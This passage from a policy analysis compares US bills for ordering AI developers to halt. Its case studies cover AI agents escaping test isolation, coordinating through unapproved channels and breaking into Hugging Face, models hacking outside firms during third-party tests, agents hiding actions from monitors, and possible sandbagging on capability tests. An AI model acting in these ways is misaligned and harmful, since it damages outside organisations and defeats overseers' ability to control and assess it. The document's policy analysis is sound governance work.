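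Homeland Security could halt only companies that meet both the bill's $100 million computing threshold and its $500 million revenue threshold. The department would value the computing power at current US cloud prices and count revenue from the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance as an online service. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill covers companies that operate a system as well as those that train one, so it could apply to a business that built its product on another developer's model.

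The revenue test may exclude the newest models. If it applies to each model separately, a system released in March 2027 could not qualify until 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026. A developer would never qualify through a powerful model it kept for its own use. If the test applies to a company's large models combined, an established developer would qualify immediately, but a new company still would not. The department could settle the question, since the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. It could also raise or lower the financial thresholds, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

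The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the government could not shut down a model just because its developer found a fault while testing it. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion may also apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt the bill. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that told models to pursue advanced exploitation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the models had not been released, and casts doubt on whether the bill would have covered the incident.

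The government could argue that it did. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment when they broke into another company's computers. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and OpenAI could say that the evaluation was still running. Congress could fix this by covering any incident that affects people or computers outside the test.

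After an incident, the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, such as cutting off one account, stopping the model from answering anyone, or shutting it down. When the department wrote rules on shutdown capability, it would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to an earlier version. The bill does not mention suspending training. Its list of possible actions is open-ended, so the department might try to order a pause, but the FRONTIER Act would provide much firmer authority for one.

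A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the department to state what the company must do to get it lifted. Government delay would therefore keep the order in force, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would eventually release the company from the order. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

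Parallel orders would be harder under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the department would need an incident at each company. A model's escape at Developer A would not justify an order to Developer B, even if B used the same training method. But companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and if several reported that their models hid actions from monitors, the department could issue an order to each.

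### A ban written by Congress

Congress could avoid these individual findings by imposing a halt itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a proposed ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. A statutory ban applies to everyone it covers, whether or not the government has evidence about them.

Several objections that companies raise against industry-wide orders would not apply to a ban passed by Congress. Congress doesn't have to invite public comment before it passes a law, and it doesn't have to give each company a hearing when it makes a general rule. A ban that named no developer would also be hard to attack as a bill of attainder. Developers could still challenge it under other parts of the Constitution.

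Deciding what the ban covered would be difficult, because a law against superintelligence has to describe something nobody has yet built, whereas an emergency order can identify an existing model. Developers would dispute whether a new model fit the description, and an agency or a court would have to decide. If the ban turned out to be too broad, Congress would have to pass another law, unless it had let an agency make exceptions.

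Congress could let an agency temporarily halt a defined group, as it did for pipelines in 2016. This power would be broader than an order to one developer but narrower than a ban, and neither House bill includes it. To add it to the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to let the Secretary define a group instead of identifying a developer, base the finding on a danger the group shares, and change the exclusivity clause to allow the wider order.

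| | Who can be bound | Trigger | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | One frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and those acting in concert with them | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing within 30 days of an application; almost no court review |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same | Full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
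| AI Kill Switch Act | One company that offers a costly AI system and earns at least $500 million a year from it | A covered incident outside structured testing | No stated limit | Reconsideration within five days of a request; D.C. Circuit |
| Statutory ban | Everyone the law describes | None beyond the law itself | Until Congress changes it, unless it sets an end date | Constitutional challenge, or a dispute over what the law covers |

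### Support, objections and prospects

Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, said the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). His Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said AI should keep advancing. A power to halt one company after an incident suits both aims, because it leaves everyone else free to continue.

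Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act and argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, Ripon Advance reported. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In June, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That complaint predates the FRONTIER Act, so it doesn't show what the group thinks of the bill's section 8.

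TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that shutdown orders could disrupt companies that use the affected models. The AI Kill Switch Act would address this partly by requiring the developer to notify users where practicable. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules on shutdown capability, but the bill does not state the same duty for emergency orders.

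The most visible argument over the FRONTIER Act has been about state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

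Neither bill had become law at the start of December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

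Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu will join the House leadership as caucus chair, which should help him get a vote on his bill. He is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's future is harder to predict because Obernolte will be in the minority and may not support Trahan's revision.

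## Should an AI halt cover one developer or every developer above a compute threshold?

An AI halt should usually start with the developer whose model caused the danger. If several developers share the danger, the order should cover the supplier or method they have in common. A compute threshold would bind some developers that don't have the problem and leave out others that do. A threshold suits a danger that comes from the scale or speed of AI development, but that kind of danger is the hardest to prove in an emergency.

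The three cases below test this view. The first two are based on incidents from 2026, and the third on a danger that people inside the leading companies have warned about.

### One developer's agents escape

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, coordinated through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible.

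OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, about a week after the main attack. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and told the public on July 21. By then, a government order could only have reduced the risk of another attack. There had been earlier chances to act. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

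To halt the model under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, but the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he was describing later models, and the Secretary would have needed evidence that the research model itself could cause a disaster.

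Most of the early evidence would have come from OpenAI, which held the agents' messages and written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms, published an analysis on August 26, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. If the Secretary had issued a provisional order on July 21 and OpenAI had applied for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have had to decide the case by August 21, five days before the outside analysis came out.

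The order would have bound OpenAI and its affiliates. It would have needed to name at least two models, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Secretary could have banned tests with reduced safeguards until OpenAI fixed its isolation, while still letting customers use GPT-5.6 Sol. The order would not have covered other developers, although OpenAI expected many of their models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

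OpenAI's most likely legal challenge would have been that the emergency was over, because it had stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. The government would have had a good answer, because OpenAI had already repaired the affected system once, in early July, and the agents got out again after it restarted the tests. FRA closed railroads on similar evidence that it could no longer rely on their assurances. The government's case would have been weaker on the size of the possible disaster.

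### Several developers share a supplier

The company Irregular tests AI models for their developers. During its security tests, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organizations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began on OpenAI's own systems. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Irregular said this was the same problem that had affected the other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

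Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July to Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's instructions told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did. But Anthropic noted in a later assessment that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported another Claude incident from its own testing of Mythos 5.

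An agency facing this problem would have to find that it was dangerous to test models with their safeguards off in an environment that might be connected to the internet, and that every Irregular customer might be doing so. It could have had good evidence for this within days. Irregular's environment had been in use for months when Anthropic began its review on July 23, and Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. Irregular knew which companies an order should cover, because it told the affected developers about the fault in late July.

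The best order would have required Irregular's customers to stop this kind of testing until someone had checked that the environment was sealed. It would have covered Google weeks before the public learned about Gemini. An order to every developer above 10^26 operations would have covered developers that had never used Irregular and left out any customer whose models fell below the threshold. Halting training as well would have stopped work unrelated to the fault.

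The FRONTIER Act only covers orders to frontier developers, so an order could reach Irregular only through one of its customers. A single order to Irregular itself, like one that stops a factory from shipping a faulty part, would have been simpler still.

An order that covered only developers that used Irregular would miss those that used other testing companies, even if those companies had made the same mistake. The agency could avoid this by defining the order by the practice instead of the supplier. But it would then have less evidence about most of the companies the order covered, because the known failures all came from one firm's environment.

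The most likely legal challenge would again be about timing, because Irregular cut off internet access in its tests entirely and said by early August that it had no open issues. Developers could also argue that their models were not equally dangerous. In Anthropic's account, an older model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Google said that Gemini stopped too. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, but such differences would help a developer seeking to be released from the order early.

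The harm would also be hard to call an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. A mandatory check of test environments would have been proportionate to this danger, but a halt to all frontier development would not have been.

### The danger is the pace of research

The third case concerns the pace of AI development rather than a single incident. AI systems now do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, and developers worry that capabilities could soon improve faster than anyone can check them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies used the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control that pace.

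To halt every leading developer on this ground, an agency would have to find that continued research at any of them could contribute to a disaster before an ordinary rulemaking could finish. The evidence is divided, as the think tank IFP explains in its assessment of the letter. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR projects that over 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032.

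But automating research may not make AI progress much faster. Anthropic's testing suggests that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, while independent testing by the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP concluded that the claims about serious risk were difficult to measure and relied more on qualitative arguments. An agency could collect more data from the companies within days, but it could not settle that disagreement as quickly.

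A threshold order would bind the leading US developers, whether or not they had automated much of their research. It would leave out foreign developers and any US developer that achieved similar results with less training compute.

Developers would probably argue that the agency had no power to issue an industry-wide order. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding about one developer's work on a particular model, and if the agency relied on an older emergency law, it would face the Supreme Court's skepticism of very broad orders. Developers could also argue that the agency had time for public comment, since even Amodei's warning gave six to twelve months, although a comment period would encourage them to rush to finish training runs.

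These problems make the third case a poor fit for an emergency order. Congress could limit automated research by statute, or expressly authorize an agency to do so, without pretending that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

### Why stop only one developer?

The main advantage of a narrow order is that the government can explain it. In the OpenAI case, officials could have pointed to particular models, a known failure and a repair that had not worked. They could have limited the order to risky internal tests and served it on one company the same day. The developer would also have known what to fix.

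A mistaken order also costs less if it halts one developer rather than every developer above the threshold. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Halting one company by mistake could still be very expensive, but its customers could often switch to another model.

Amodei's essay did not propose a halt, but it gave a reason to look beyond one company. He considered it a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier developer to behave as if the attack had been its own. If he is right, an order to OpenAI alone would stop the company whose problem had become public but leave similar problems at other developers.

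A narrow order could also give developers a reason to hide incidents. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and published what it found. Its models had entered three organizations, and neither of the two it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. If the government had halted Anthropic because of that disclosure, another developer might have decided not to search its own records. Google, by contrast, confirmed its incident only after a newspaper reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safeguards had worked, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities. Google may therefore not have hidden the incident from the government, but a regulator that relied on public disclosures would have known about Anthropic in July and Google only in September.

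Reporting duties would help. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and would fine violators up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A developer might still hide an incident and risk the fine to avoid a halt, especially if its rivals could keep working. The government could weaken the incentive to hide incidents by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a milder order.

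Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that even a narrow power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argued that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a bill immediately to resolve a cyberattack. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first objection partly applies to the OpenAI case, where an order would have come after the attack. But the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19, so a faster alarm and order might have limited what they did.

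### Why stop them all?

An order to every leading developer would change their incentives. If only one of two companies slows down, the other gains customers and moves ahead, so each may keep going even though both would prefer to slow down together. Axios described this in its headline as a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote alongside the letter that companies "must coordinate to slow down the race". A binding order could let them slow down together without having to trust each other.

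Covering every developer above a compute threshold would also make favoritism harder. The AI Futures Project, a research group that favors slowing AI development, claims in *How to pace the US frontier* that a compute-based slowdown gives a government no way to punish one company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a developer might value that protection. The claim is slightly overstated, because officials who know each company's approximate compute could choose a threshold that covers one company and exempts another. Writing the threshold into law before an emergency gives better protection than choosing it during one.

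Many people who want the option to slow down do not support an immediate halt. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". OpenAI's supporting statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also placed the need for pacing in the future. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

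Two months later, Amodei (2026) was more direct, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use through a well-defined process. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree partly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thought that making it very small would take many years.

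An industry-wide halt would cover companies the government had no evidence against. It could also take useful models away from people defending computer systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere". Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. The government could reduce this harm by stopping research and training while letting customers keep using existing models. The AI Futures Project suggests doing this by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

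Even that would not stop all progress. The AI Futures Project concedes that developers could prepare training data for later use, and that human researchers could keep making existing models more efficient.

Foreign competition is the objection with the most political support. Thierer pointed out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. In September, President Trump rejected the calls for limits and was more concerned about losing the US lead over China. WLRN reported that he also mocked industry leaders for requesting regulation that would, he wrote, "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

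The risk of losing the US lead over China depends on how long the halt lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. If China's progress continued unchanged, a 45-day halt would use up about a fifth to just over a third of it. But the group thinks much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods, so a US halt would slow China too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. These figures come from people who want a slowdown, and nobody can test them directly, but they suggest that a halt of a few weeks and a halt of a year carry very different risks.

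### What would a 10^26 threshold catch?

Nobody has an exact count of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028. The number of developers would be smaller, because some would have several of these models.

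That forecast points to one way a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are ordinary by then.

More efficient training would call for a lower threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.3 x 10^25 next year and about 1.1 x 10^25 the year after. A developer could then match today's frontier with 11% of the compute that would make it eligible for an order.

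In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. OpenAI had earlier estimated a halving about every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. The table applies each rate to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Rate of improvement | Operations needed in one year | In two years | In four years |
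|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 1.2 x 10^24 |
| Compute needed halves every 8 months | 3.5 x 10^25 | 1.3 x 10^25 | 1.6 x 10^24 |
| Compute needed halves every 16 months | 5.9 x 10^25 | 3.5 x 10^25 | 1.3 x 10^25 |

Even at the slowest rate, the threshold would have to fall by almost two-thirds in two years to keep covering equally capable models. But these rates are for general performance, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may not fall at the same rate.

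A lower threshold would last longer but cover more companies at the start. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models above 10^25 operations if the developer also exceeded a minimum for AI revenue or research spending, according to BestHub. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^25 would last about two years longer than one of 10^26. The financial minimum would keep out small developers, but that would include any that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

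Distillation creates another gap. A developer can train a smaller model on a larger model's answers to copy some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. The FRONTIER Act's count probably leaves out the compute another company used to train the larger model. A distilled model could fall below the threshold even if the model it learned from was well above it.

A training threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. OpenAI said the agents mainly responsible for its incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and that agents on separate tests had pooled their work. Two models with the same training compute could therefore pose very different dangers, depending on how many copies a developer runs, how long it lets them work and what they can access.

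Officials could measure capabilities directly instead. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, including private ones that developers can't prepare for. But developers might train a model to do badly on the tests, and auditors would need access to unreleased models to detect this. In an emergency, checking a developer's compute records is much quicker than testing all its models. A threshold is therefore useful for deciding in advance which companies must report incidents, keep records and be ready to receive an order, but it is much weaker evidence that all of them should stop.

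### Designs between one and all

An agency could define the order by model or technique, as the FAA defines a grounding by aircraft type. If a developer had published a dangerous model, everyone running it would have to stop. In the Irregular case, the order could cover anyone who tests models with reduced safeguards on a machine that can reach the internet. Companies can check whether a machine is connected, so they would know whether the order applied to them.

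Automated research is harder to define. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, since the same model might write code for a new training method and fix a billing system on the same day.

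A waiting period would restrict the activity that causes the concern without stopping a developer's business, but it might have little effect. Using his group's model, Lifland estimated that Amodei's version, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He called the estimate highly uncertain. A waiting period also does little about a model that is already dangerous, so it suits a lasting rule better than an emergency order.

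Another option is to stop a whole group and release each developer that shows it doesn't share the danger. PHMSA can release pipeline operators this way when they replace suspect pipe. In the Irregular case, a developer could have searched its test records and proved that its new environment was sealed in order to be released. A large company can do the search in about two days, as Anthropic did.

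A group order with individual release would reward openness, because the company with the best records could be the first to restart. Under a single-developer order, a company that admits to an incident may be the only one that has to stop. The group design fits IFP's recommendation that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

The government would still need a way to check what developers told it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that the companies have not given them the full access they promised. He also thought developers could easily game written risk reports. A small developer with few staff might wait longest for release even if its models were the least dangerous.

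The agency could limit that harm by starting with a short group order and following it with individual ones. For example, it could halt a risky kind of testing for 21 days at every developer that uses it, and require each to preserve its records and report similar incidents. On day 22, any developer could resume testing unless the agency had issued it an individual order, based on evidence specific to that developer.

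The AI Futures Project recommends a similar sequence on a larger scale, with a temporary pause on improving frontier models until more precise limits are ready. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a version that developers could agree on in advance. One auditor would test all their models, and all the developers would pause if any model failed. A developer that reported a failure would lose less ground to its rivals, which might make it more willing to report. But one weak test could also stop several companies needlessly.

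The length of the first stage would be a compromise. Developers can search their own records within days, but independent investigations take longer. The analysis of the Hugging Face attack came out five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and METR's agreement to investigate the Claude incidents had an initial term of eight weeks. A 21-day order would have expired before either investigation finished, so the agency would have had to use company records and its own inspections to decide which developers to keep halted.

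A short group order would have worked best in the Irregular case, where the developers shared a fault they could find and fix quickly. In the OpenAI case it would have stopped competitors before anyone had evidence against them, although the government might have accepted that for a few days if it feared the same agents were active elsewhere. If the danger is the pace of research across the industry, inspectors would probably not identify one company as the source in three weeks, and the order would expire with the race still going on.
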